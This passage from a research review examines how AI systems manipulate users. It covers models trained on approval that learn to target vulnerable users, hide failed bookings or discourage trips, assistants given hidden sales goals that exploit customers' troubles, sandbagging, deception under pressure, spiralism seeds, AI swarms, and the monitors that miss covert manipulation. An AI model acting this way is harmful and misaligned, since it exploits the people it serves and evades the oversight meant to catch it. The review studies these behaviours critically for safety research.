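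Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the scores were often no worse than before training. The model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from before training. The tests consist of quiz questions, requests for feedback and half-finished sentences, which don't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies.

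Reading actual conversations at random might not have helped much either. Suppose the model encouraged a harmful habit in every conversation with the vulnerable 2% and in no others. A reviewer who read 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and a reviewer who saw just one could dismiss it as a slip. Sorting the conversations by type of user would make the pattern obvious, but only if the reviewer knew which types to compare, and few would think to compare people who like red with people who like blue.

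The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. About a man three days off methamphetamine, it wrote that it needed to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". This looks like the evidence of intent that some definitions of manipulation require, but the instructions had told the model to keep looking for a deeper motive, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

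### Two remedies that partly backfired

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. But scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a provider relying on them would have thought the remedy had worked.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that turned the removed conversations into examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to raise doubts about the trip instead. A traveller would soon find out that she had no ticket,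 but she might never realise that the assistant had discouraged her from going. The filter missed this tactic even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding the error was deceptive.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the filter let through. The filter evaluated each of these separately.

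These conversations were very short, with one or two replies from the model. The researchers also tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the behaviour was not significantly worse. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on approval can learn quick ways to please a vulnerable user, but not that it can learn to accept low ratings at first in order to change someone over time, as in the mathematical example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

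### Repetitions on other models

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result wasn't limited to one model. Later experiments by other teams have been more mixed.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, built a new therapy setting and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the conversations that simulated users had rated most highly. They then gave the model a general test of deception. In one version of the training, it answered deceptively 27.9% of the time when no users were biased towards harmful support, 30.5% when 10% were, 28.8% when 20% were, and 36.5% when all were. This is thin evidence for their conclusion that a biased minority of 10% is enough to make a model more deceptive. The published percentages imply a test of about 180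 questions, so the increase at 10% amounts to about five answers, and most of it disappears at 20%.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) ran the closest replication, in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three of the original settings, made half of the simulated users gameable, and trained 11 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, none newer than the original Llama 3. Their main measure was how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than other users. This difference was smaller for larger models in the therapy setting (rank correlation with size −0.84), but greater for larger models in the advice (0.81) and political (0.72) settings.

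To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. But larger models became safer, as in the therapy setting, only once the researchers also removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. Larger models seem to respond more carefully to an explicit statement that someone is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting a desire for approval in a person's tone and exploiting it.

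Much of the protection in the therapy setting came from earlier safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest models that had it. A model's behaviour before training on approval poorly predicted its behaviour afterwards. One 4-billion-parameter model initially treated the two kinds of user alike but ended up worse than smaller models in the same family. GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies, and its ratings matched those of three human raters about as closely as the raters matched one another. However, it rated the therapy and advice replies as less harmful than the human raters did.

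None of these training experiments used a leading commercial model. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, but gave them a hidden goal through instructions instead of training. They had 15 models play a company's customer assistant, recorded which of two options each recommended, and then told it to sell the other. In one case, an airline customer could choose a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's remark that money was tight as a reason to take the voucher.

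Jiang and colleagues wrote the customers' messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then calculated

targeting = (rise in exploitation of vulnerable customers when the model has a goal) − (the same rise for their matched counterparts).

For the nine open models together, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. Twelve of the 15 models used one or both as leverage. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception among the newest models, since it pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. Two AI judges labelled the 619,600 replies, and two people checked a sample of 300. The study shows that many recent models will exploit a customer's troubles when a business gives them a motive, but it doesn't test whether training on approval would teach them to do this.

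### Fifteen strategies in four turns

A conversation of several turns leaves more room for tactics. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, had GPT-4o play the user in 1,000 scenarios of four turns each, with 13 different models as the assistant. The scenarios were about emotional support, unclear rules, public affairs, shopping and life plans. Each gave the user a personality with some weak points, and gave the assistant an objective that the user couldn't see. The 15 strategies fall into three groups:

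- Information: inventing facts, faking authority, doubling down, denying facts, obfuscation, and undermining the user's view of events.
- Emotion: flattering answers, flattering feedback, false urgency, encouraging dependence, and emotional blackmail.
- Strategy: bluffing, feints, tactical deception, and "sandbagging", or pretending to be less capable.

GPT-4o also acted as the judge. It read the assistant's private reasoning as well as its replies and scored each strategy from 0 to 10, so a conversation could score up to 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30, significantly above the other nine models. These four are also among the five most capable models in the test by a general ranking, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, scored lower on manipulation.

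Flattering feedback, tactical deception and sandbagging were the most common strategies, each averaging above 3. Doubling down and denying facts never occurred in 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues suggest that standard safety training penalises open contradiction but not subtler tactics. If so, a monitor that looks for denials of fact will find very little.

The judge also rated how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement. These ratings, averaged by model and type of scenario, fell as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were most strongly linked to lower ratings. But GPT-4o played the user and judged both the tactics and the user's resistance, so the correlation may largely reflect assumptions built into GPT-4o about how manipulation works. Akbulut and colleagues found only an unreliable link in real people.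 Fourteen human annotators scored 1,680 of the CogManip conversations, which provides a check on the labels but not on whether the tactics would work on a person.

### Thirty days of growing delusion

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) followed models for longer in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. They wrote 30 messages from a stressed, isolated man who sleeps badly and whose odd experiences gradually turn into psychotic beliefs, some of them about the AI system itself. In late 2025 they sent these to 15 models, one message a day. Four trained psychology students rated every reply on a scale from naive engagement to a settled clinical view of the man's condition. The researchers distinguish four patterns in how the models' behaviour developed.

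| Course | Models | When the model described the problem in clinical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Early alarm | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3, with immediate advice to stop using the chatbot and seek help |
| Recognition without protection | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14, but with no advice to take a break from the chatbot |
| Late, unstable recognition | Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 21 or later |
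| Joining in the delusion | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 don't fit neatly into any of these. Both recognised the problem by day 6 and on most days advised the man to step back from the chatbot. Opus 4.5 also gave him a lot of emotional support. Sterna and colleagues regard Haiku 4.5's reaction on day 3 as premature. Someone sent away that early, with only mild symptoms, might turn to another chatbot.

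The long script revealed differences between the models that a 20-day test would have missed. GPT-4o first described the man's state in clinical terms on day 22, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Claude Opus 4.1 abruptly changed its approach on day 21 and ended the conversation on day 30.

A strength of this study is that it used human raters throughout. They agreed well on when a model had recognised the problem, but much less on how much emotional support it gave. Each model went through the script only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Because the man's messages were the same whatever the chatbot wrote, the study shows how models respond to someone's decline but not whether they speed it up.

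### Fourteen tasks and a supervisor's trust

An agent that works for someone over a long period can also mislead them about its work. In *Simulating and Understanding Deceptive Behaviors in Long-Horizon Interactions*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one AI agent carry out 14 linked tasks for an imaginary start-up, from market research to a launch plan, while another supervised it. Random events put the working agent under pressure, such as news that part of its survey data was missing or, at the highest pressure, that all of its primary research was lost.

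The supervisor started with a trust rating of zero for the agent and revised it, on a scale from −1 to 1, after each attempt at a task. After the last task, a separate AI auditor read the whole record for signs of deception, since a claim may be recognizable as false only when compared with something the agent wrote several tasks earlier. Across 11 models, deception ranged from negligible to frequent and severe. It increased with pressure, and the supervisor had less trust in agents that deceived more.

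Poor work could explain both an agent's deception and its supervisor's loss of trust, because an agent that does poor work will disappoint its supervisor and have more to hide. The supervisor was also unusually well placed to notice inconsistencies, because it kept summaries of earlier exchanges and copies of the documents.

### What simulated users leave out

According to Mitchell and colleagues, most user simulators cover only a few sessions, and over longer spans the model playing the user drifts into implausible situations. It also has trouble keeping the user's personality steady as their circumstances change. Time is also hard to simulate. Someone who mentions depression ten times in one afternoon may just be curious, while ten mentions over ten weeks are more worrying, even though the two can produce about the same amount of text.

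A model that plays someone of a particular age or background may also rely on stereotypes from its training data. This is a problem for research on vulnerability, because the simulated person may be a caricature of a gullible one. The choice of model matters too, since the satisfaction ratings from Eshuijs and colleagues' simulated users agreed poorly with those from a second model.

A simulation also cannot reveal a kind of harm that is absent from the training data of the model playing the user. For example, a model trained on text from before chatbots were common would be unlikely to produce the ritual text that one person in the Stanford chat logs pasted into each new conversation.

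Evidence from real people supports some of the simulated findings. The ratings from Claude's users and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update make it reasonable to assume that some people reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people checking their answers. Sabour and colleagues' experiment partly checks Jiang and colleagues' results, because real people took the customer's place.

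The evidence that agents trained on approval target a vulnerable minority, and that the two remedies fail, comes only from simulated users. A provider could test for the targeting without exposing anyone to new harm by grouping the conversations it already holds according to whether the user showed signs of vulnerability, then comparing the advice each group received on the same question.

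## Influence from several AI agents at once

Suppose that before she signs in September, Ruth also asks a shopping agent, her bank's chatbot and a search assistant about loans. All three put Northgate first, as her budget assistant does. Four AI systems could come to favour the same mediocre lender in at least four ways:

- One operator directs them. Northgate might pay all four companies, or run some of the agents itself.
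- They run on the same model and share its slant. The four companies may have built their products on one language model whose training text happened to praise Northgate.
- They influence one another. The shopping agent reads the budget assistant's notes, finds Northgate there and recommends it, and the budget assistant later finds that recommendation in Ruth's records.
- They are separate systems, but their makers reward the same thing. If users give high ratings to advice that settles a matter quickly, four models trained on ratings may each learn to recommend whichever lender pays out fastest.

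The agents could be giving Ruth the same advice because an operator planned it, or because they were trained on a common reward, which requires no plan. If Northgate is paying for the recommendations, they could stop once the payments are exposed. If the cause is a common reward, there are no payments to expose, and a fifth agent trained in the same way would give Ruth the same advice.

The cause of the agreement also determines how strong it is as evidence. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two lenders and initially thinks each is equally likely to be the better choice. Four systems, each of which picks the better lender 70% of the time, all recommend Northgate. If their errors are independent, each recommendation multiplies the odds in Northgate's favor by 7/3, and the four together make it 97% likely that Northgate is the better choice. If all four run on one model that always gives them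 the same answer, the probability is only 70%, even though Ruth sees the same four recommendations.

### Panels of AI advisers

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people go along with a group because they assume the others are more likely to be right, from normative conformity, in which they want to fit in or avoid the social cost of disagreeing. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people answered an easy visual question after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer, and they conformed in 37% of trials. Informational conformity makes sense when advisers are independent. Chatbots can't shun anyone, so people have little reason to agree with them just to fit in, but they may still feel pressure to do so.

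*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied both kinds with 348 people and questions that had right answers. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three things: whether someone in 1990s America earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. People's first answers were right 64% of the time.

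In two of the tasks, people's final answers were slightly more accurate with three advisers than with one, rising from 70.6% to 73.7% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further. The size of the panel had little consistent effect on how often people followed it, but agreement within the panel had a large effect. The table shows the percentage of cases in which people switched from their first answer to the majority's.

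| Task | Three advisers, all agree | Three, one dissents | Five advisers, all agree | Five, one dissents | Five, split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Switching to a unanimous panel's answer was often wise, because the panel was usually right. But people relied on it too much when they were right at first and the panel was wrong. When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, people kept their correct answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one of the three dissented. The figures were 42% and 75% for reoffending, and 32% and 65% for dating.

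A lone dissenter among five had less effect. It significantly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks but not in the income task, and it didn't significantly help people keep their correct answers in any task. A 3–2 split mostly lowered people's confidence and didn't make them more accurate than they had been before the advice.

However, Tsuchiya and Baba didn't control when the advisers agreed. Agreement depended on the case, and a profile that misleads all three models probably misleads people too. Someone who got such a case right may have been guessing, and so been ready to change their answer whether or not the advisers all agreed. The dissenter's true effect could therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

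### A companion who holds out

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, did control whether one of the agents dissented. Their 480 participants talked with an AI agent that urged them to eat better. For three-quarters of them, a second AI agent called Yuu joined the conversation, supposedly hearing the same arguments for the first time. The researchers had Yuu either become persuaded on the third of five turns or remain unconvinced. Some participants chatted with Yuu about everyday habits beforehand.

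People with an AI companion that stayed unconvinced changed their attitude by 0.36 points less, on a five-point scale, than people with no companion. When the companion was persuaded, people changed about 0.27 points more than those with no companion if there had been a friendly chat first, and about 0.16 points less if there had not. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the paper's title overstates the result. The experiment is better evidence that a sceptical AI agent makes people harder to persuade, in this case by good advice about food.

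Participants reported a jump in their own acceptance at the same turn when Yuu gave in. But they gave these ratings afterwards, while rereading the conversation, and the researchers had already trained them to judge whether Yuu accepted the persuasion, so they may have worked out what the experiment was about.

### Where the experiments conflict

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether several agents shift people's opinions more than one agent does. Just over 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. Every participant read the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of speakers differed. When the agents disagreed with them, participants in the three-agent group moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point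 scale, while those with a single agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one.

People felt more pressure to agree with five agents than with one, but they didn't report learning more from them. One participant compared the five to a high-school clique. Song and colleagues conclude that groups of AI agents produce normative but not informational conformity, perhaps because people assume that all the agents draw on the same system and so treat their agreement as one opinion repeated. Ruth would be right to treat her four assistants' agreement that way if they shared a model.

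Tsuchiya and Baba dispute this and present their own results as a counterexample. Some of their participants wrote that the majority seemed more likely to be correct. In some groups, people who considered the AI advisers intelligent followed them more. The second finding is weak evidence, since only three of the 18 correlations they tested between such impressions and behaviour were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The evidence against informational conformity is also weak, because Song and colleagues had about 30 people in each group and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

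The disagreement is probably due in part to the kind of question asked. Several advisers could help find the answer to whether a man earned over $50,000, but no number of chatbots can settle whether someone ought to like self-driving cars. Ruth's choice of lender involves both kinds of question.

The studies also seem to conflict on whether more agents have more influence. Three agents influenced opinions more than one did, but larger panels didn't reliably make people more compliant in the prediction tasks. However, the agents in the opinion study always agreed with one another, because the researchers had written their arguments. The prediction models often disagreed, and a panel of five is more likely to include a dissenter than a panel of three. Adding advisers may therefore increase the pressure only if they keep agreeing. An operator can arrange for them to agree, and agents that share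 a model may agree anyway.

Song and colleagues suggest that five agents were no more persuasive than one because people resist when they feel their freedom to choose is under threat. They offered this explanation after seeing the result and didn't test it. The people who met five agents were about seven years younger on average than the others, and younger people reported more pressure from five agents, so age may account for some of the pressure they reported. Some of it may also have come from the host, a separate agent that ran the discussion. Two participants said they felt left out when the host pointed out that the others all agreed.

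### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Everyone in these experiments knew they were talking to AI systems. From November 2024 to March 2025, however, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. On the forum, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

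*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its results, describes a system that randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. For personalised replies, a language model first guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the post's author from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content.

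Generic replies earned a delta 17% of the time, personalised ones 18%, and those in the forum's own style 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users' replies. Guessing people's characteristics added almost nothing, in line with the small effect of personal information in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The team reported that no forum member had said they suspected AI had written the comments.

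The comparison with ordinary users is less reliable than the comparison among the three kinds of reply, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI repliers. They also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because those posts later disappeared from the forum. If users who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rates are too high. Giving a delta is also a public courtesy on a forum built around awarding them, and the team reported no follow-up on whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

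Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the identities the accounts assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers can assess an argument without knowing who wrote it, but they can't properly assess testimony if they don't know it was invented. At least some of the replies were therefore manipulation under most definitions in use, and the success rates don't measure only the effect of argument.

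The researchers did not have consent from the people they tried to persuade, and they broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that people came to the forum asking for counterarguments, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The forum's moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

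The university called the risks minimal, defended the value of the findings and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish.

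One team ran all the accounts, so this is a real case of a single operator. But the system posted only one reply to each author, and the accounts didn't support one another. The study shows that AI accounts can pass as people for four months and win arguments, but it didn't test what effect five accounts would have had by agreeing in the same thread.

### Spiralism

Mystical writing spread among chatbot users in 2025 with no known operator behind it. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and found a common pattern. Typically, a person reported in April that their ChatGPT had "awakened" as a character with its own name. By summer, the person's account was posting long AI-written texts about spirals, recursion and machine consciousness. These ideas form a loose creed that its followers call Spiralism.

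The material spread in two main forms. "Seeds" are prompts written to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" are files that describe a particular character in enough detail to recreate it elsewhere. Users posted both, often at a chatbot's suggestion, and pasted them into other companies' systems. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. A user commenting on Lopez's post, who had been through months of this, described recreating one character in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Models that reason at length before answering tended to drop the role.

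Users also carried messages between two chatbots by copying and pasting. One exchange switched to an encoding that people can't read without converting it, so the users may not have known what they were passing on. Some of the posts were openly meant to become training text for future models.

This is the clearest case so far of AI systems influencing one another through people, but the users' reliance on the same model also explains much of it. Nearly all the cases began with ChatGPT, mostly with GPT-4o, and users who had never been in contact arrived at the same themes. Some were upset to find insights they thought were their own on other people's pages. The surge started in early April, weeks before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew. It slowed in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, although the company brought the model back within days. If passing seeds from user to user had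 been enough to keep it going, retiring one model should have had less effect.

Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Nobody can check the guess, because Lopez went looking for such accounts and could seldom see the private conversations behind them. For the same reasons, the post can't show how many people tried a seed and lost interest.

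Lopez calls the characters parasitic when they harm their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, and thinks that most do. One commenter objected that this treats people as carriers and ignores what they believe. Someone convinced that a sentient being is in distress, the commenter argued, would naturally post on its behalf out of misguided kindness. Lopez replied that a user's good motives don't make the relationship harmless. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, more usefully examines what the comparison with parasites would predict. One measurable quantity would be how many new cases each case leads to on average. If that number is below one, the material dies out unless models keep producing it unprompted.

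### The warning about swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) is about deliberate campaigns. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them fairly easy to spot.

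The central danger they describe is a false consensus. Agents posing as unconnected people express the same view in many different communities and like one another's posts. Readers take this for independent agreement and adjust their own opinions, because people often respond more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. Ruth's four recommendations would mislead her in the same way if one company were behind them. A swarm's agents could also belong to a community for years and slowly change how its members talk and what they see as normal.

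A campaign can also reach people who never see its posts. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at programs that collect training text for language models. If a model absorbs the false stories, an assistant with no connection to the campaign may repeat them to anyone who uses it.

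Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are possible and depend on how platforms are run, and they acknowledge the best-known counterexample. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI removes.

Sceptics reply that the cost of writing was never the main obstacle to mass persuasion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that persuading people on a large scale is hard, that campaigns struggle to reach the people they want to influence, and that the large effects many predicted for the 2024 elections didn't happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI companies investigating influence operations found little sign that people had widely shared the content.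 It also cites an estimate that AI produced only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media.

These figures include only activity that someone noticed, so they miss the swarms that hide best. Nobody suspected the Zurich accounts for months, and they collected over 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of users' approval. But they posted in a forum where people ask strangers to argue with them, while on most of the internet a swarm has to attract attention first. For now, the sceptics have the better evidence about elections, but that evidence applies less to small communities, where a few dozen accounts run patiently could produce much of the conversation.

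The conformity experiments suggest another limit. Agreement influenced people most when it was unanimous, and on an open platform real people will usually dissent. A swarm would have to outnumber them or drive them away, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to harass critics until they withdraw from public life. Ruth talks with her four assistants in private, so if they all agree, she will hear disagreement only if she thinks to ask someone else.

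### Many agents over many weeks

Hardly any evidence covers both long periods and many agents. Each conformity experiment took place in a single sitting, and the Zurich accounts were active for four months but generally interacted with each author only once. The spiralism cases involve months of contact and sometimes several chatbots, but they are striking examples with no comparison group. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates influence campaigns from start to finish but leaves comparing them with real ones to later work.

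There is even less evidence about separate systems with a common reward. Kirk and colleagues found that leading models became warmer each year from 2023 to 2025. A common reward could explain this, since competing companies moved in the same direction with no known agreement. The companies may also have copied one another or trained their models on one another's text.

The missing studies matter because the total effect of several agents depends heavily on how their individual effects combine. In the earlier calculation of fading, the effect of weekly conversations with one agent levelled off at about 5 points. With five agents, it would level off at about 25 points if their effects add up, but would stay close to 5 if people treat the other four as repetition. It could be lower still if five agreeing agents provoke the resistance that Song and colleagues suspect.

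## Testing monitors that follow one person's conversations

Most monitors that researchers have tested read one reply or one short conversation at a time. That works well for detecting a lie or a threat, but Ruth's assistant told her nothing false and spread its bias over some forty sessions. To detect that bias, a monitor would probably have to examine the history of her sessions, the changes in her views, or the activity inside the model, and researchers have tested these approaches much less.

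### Single replies

Jiang and colleagues, who gave customer assistants hidden sales goals, also tested whether an outsider could recognise the resulting replies. Their imagined auditor can read the customer's message and the assistant's reply but not the company's instructions. The auditor has to distinguish ordinary sales talk from replies that use a customer's troubles as a reason to buy. Before blaming the company, it also has to work out whether the company asked the assistant to push an option, because models sometimes do this without being asked.

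The researchers trained small language models as classifiers on replies from nine open models that had an openly stated goal. They then tested them on new scenarios, six commercial models, and assistants with other kinds of instructions. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best classifier was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it also had the customer's message. General-purpose AI models without this training averaged at most 62%, so a provider that just asks a chatbot to look for manipulation will probably get poor results.

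The customer's message matters because the same reply can be manipulative to one person and harmless to another. The researchers replaced the sentence about the customer's situation with its opposite and relabelled the replies. The label changed in 4,226 cases, even though the reply was the same. A classifier given only the replies did no better than chance on these cases, while one given both messages got 96% right. In a long relationship, the remark that makes a reply manipulative may be months old, so a monitor that reads only Ruth's latest message will miss the credit union she mentioned in March.

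The classifiers made more mistakes with vulnerable customers, for whom mistakes matter most. For open models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to customers who had mentioned a vulnerability, compared with 8% to 16% for customers who had said the opposite, perhaps because comforting and exploitative replies both mention the customer's troubles. The classifiers also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training. They ranked an exploitative reply above ordinary sales talk 73% of the time, compared with 84% when trained on the same number of replies covering all four kinds.

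When the company told its assistant to hide the goal, exploitation was still detectable, but the classifiers could hardly distinguish cases the company had asked for from unprompted ones. Their chance of ranking an instructed case above an unprompted one fell from about 94% to 61% for the open models and 53% for the commercial ones. When the assistant had to hide its goal by giving only plain facts, the figure fell to 48%, no better than chance. Two people who tried the task on a sample of 50 covert replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding covert examples to the training raised the figure for commercial models to 84%, so the difficulty was partly due to a lack of such examples.

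A classifier like this might flag the June reply in which Ruth's assistant responded to her sleeplessness by talking about fast payouts. It could not detect whether Northgate was paying for the recommendation, and it probably would not flag an accurate table that listed Northgate first.

### Whole sessions

A monitor that reads a whole session can check whether the assistant changed the subject or kept returning to one option. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play both assistants and users in eight kinds of decision, such as whether to report misconduct at work. Some assistants were told to lead the user to a worse decision. A language model then judged each conversation using intent-aware prompting, which directs the model to consider what each side is trying to achieve.

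The monitor almost never flagged a harmless assistant, but it missed 73% of the malicious ones. When the researchers asked it for a manipulation score from 0 to 10 and set the threshold at 2, it missed 20%. They chose the threshold that worked best in these conversations, so it may do worse on new ones. Detection was most accurate for financial decisions. The researchers suggest this is because misleading investment claims and pressure, neither of which Ruth's assistant used, are easy to recognise.

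Assistants that planned their strategy before speaking received lower manipulation scores, and the simulated users resisted them less. The monitor was therefore worst at catching the most effective manipulators. A provider that used the monitor to select conversations for training could teach its model to plan better, much as the filter in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment left the model with a subtler tactic. The sessions were also short, with at most one extra exchange.

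Yue and colleagues scored longer sessions for 15 manipulation strategies, but their judge could read the assistant's private reasoning, which an outside auditor can't.

*AICompanionBench* (2026) compares the judgements of six open models with a human annotator's on 2,123 conversations with AI companions. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark draws on a larger set of conversations but includes only those that at least four of the same six models had flagged as unsafe. It therefore excludes unsafe conversations that most of the models missed, and can't show how often they miss them.

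Neighbouring turns in a conversation resemble each other, so researchers who treat every turn of a long session as separate evidence will overestimate how much evidence they have. If neighbouring turns had a correlation of 0.5, for instance, a conversation of 36 turns would provide only as much information about its average as 12 independent turns. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analyses 202 real conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots. Its labels for manipulation include "compliance drift", in which a user's boundaries gradually dissolve. Its 11,639 pairs of turns are not independent, and they come from just five people, whose habits may be unusual.

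### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations is manipulative, which is close to the rate at which Anthropic's classifier found severe potential for distorted beliefs in Claude conversations. A monitor catches 90% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 conversations it catches 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so the share of its alarms that are right is

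90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

For half of its flags to be correct, a monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of harmless conversations. Researchers would need a very large test to establish such a low rate. A monitor that raised no false alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%.

The monitors tested so far fall well short of this. Jiang and colleagues' classifiers were tested on a set of replies of which 9% were exploitative, a far higher share than in the example. About two-thirds of their alarms were correct, averaged over different levels of strictness.

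How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only sends the conversation to a slower and better monitor, 999 false alarms do very little harm, but they do a lot if each one suspends an account or sends the conversation to an employee.

### Counting flags across sessions

A history of sessions can help because a repeated pattern is less likely to be an accident. For example, a weak monitor might flag only 20% of manipulative sessions and 1% of harmless ones, while one user in 1,000 has an assistant that manipulates them in all forty of their sessions. The table shows what happens if the monitor raises an alarm only after a certain number of flags.

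| Flags needed in 40 sessions | Manipulated users caught | Other users wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 99% | 0.75% | 12% |
| 4 | 97% | 0.07% | 59% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.005% | 95% |

A monitor that misses four out of five manipulative sessions can therefore be very good at finding manipulated people. But the calculation assumes that false flags are spread randomly across users, and they would probably cluster on certain users instead. For example, someone who often writes about debt will get many sympathetic replies that mention debt, which the monitor may wrongly flag. If just 1% of ordinary users had the same 20% flag rate as manipulated users, the share of alarms that are correct in the last row would drop from 95% to about 9%.

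Counting also fails if the monitor can't recognise any single session as suspicious. For Ruth's assistant, it would be better to record each recommendation and test the whole record for bias. Ruth can check this record more easily than an estimate of her state of mind, and the record is much less noisy.

### Following a person through time

Mitchell and colleagues want monitors to follow the user as well. Their proposal has three main parts.

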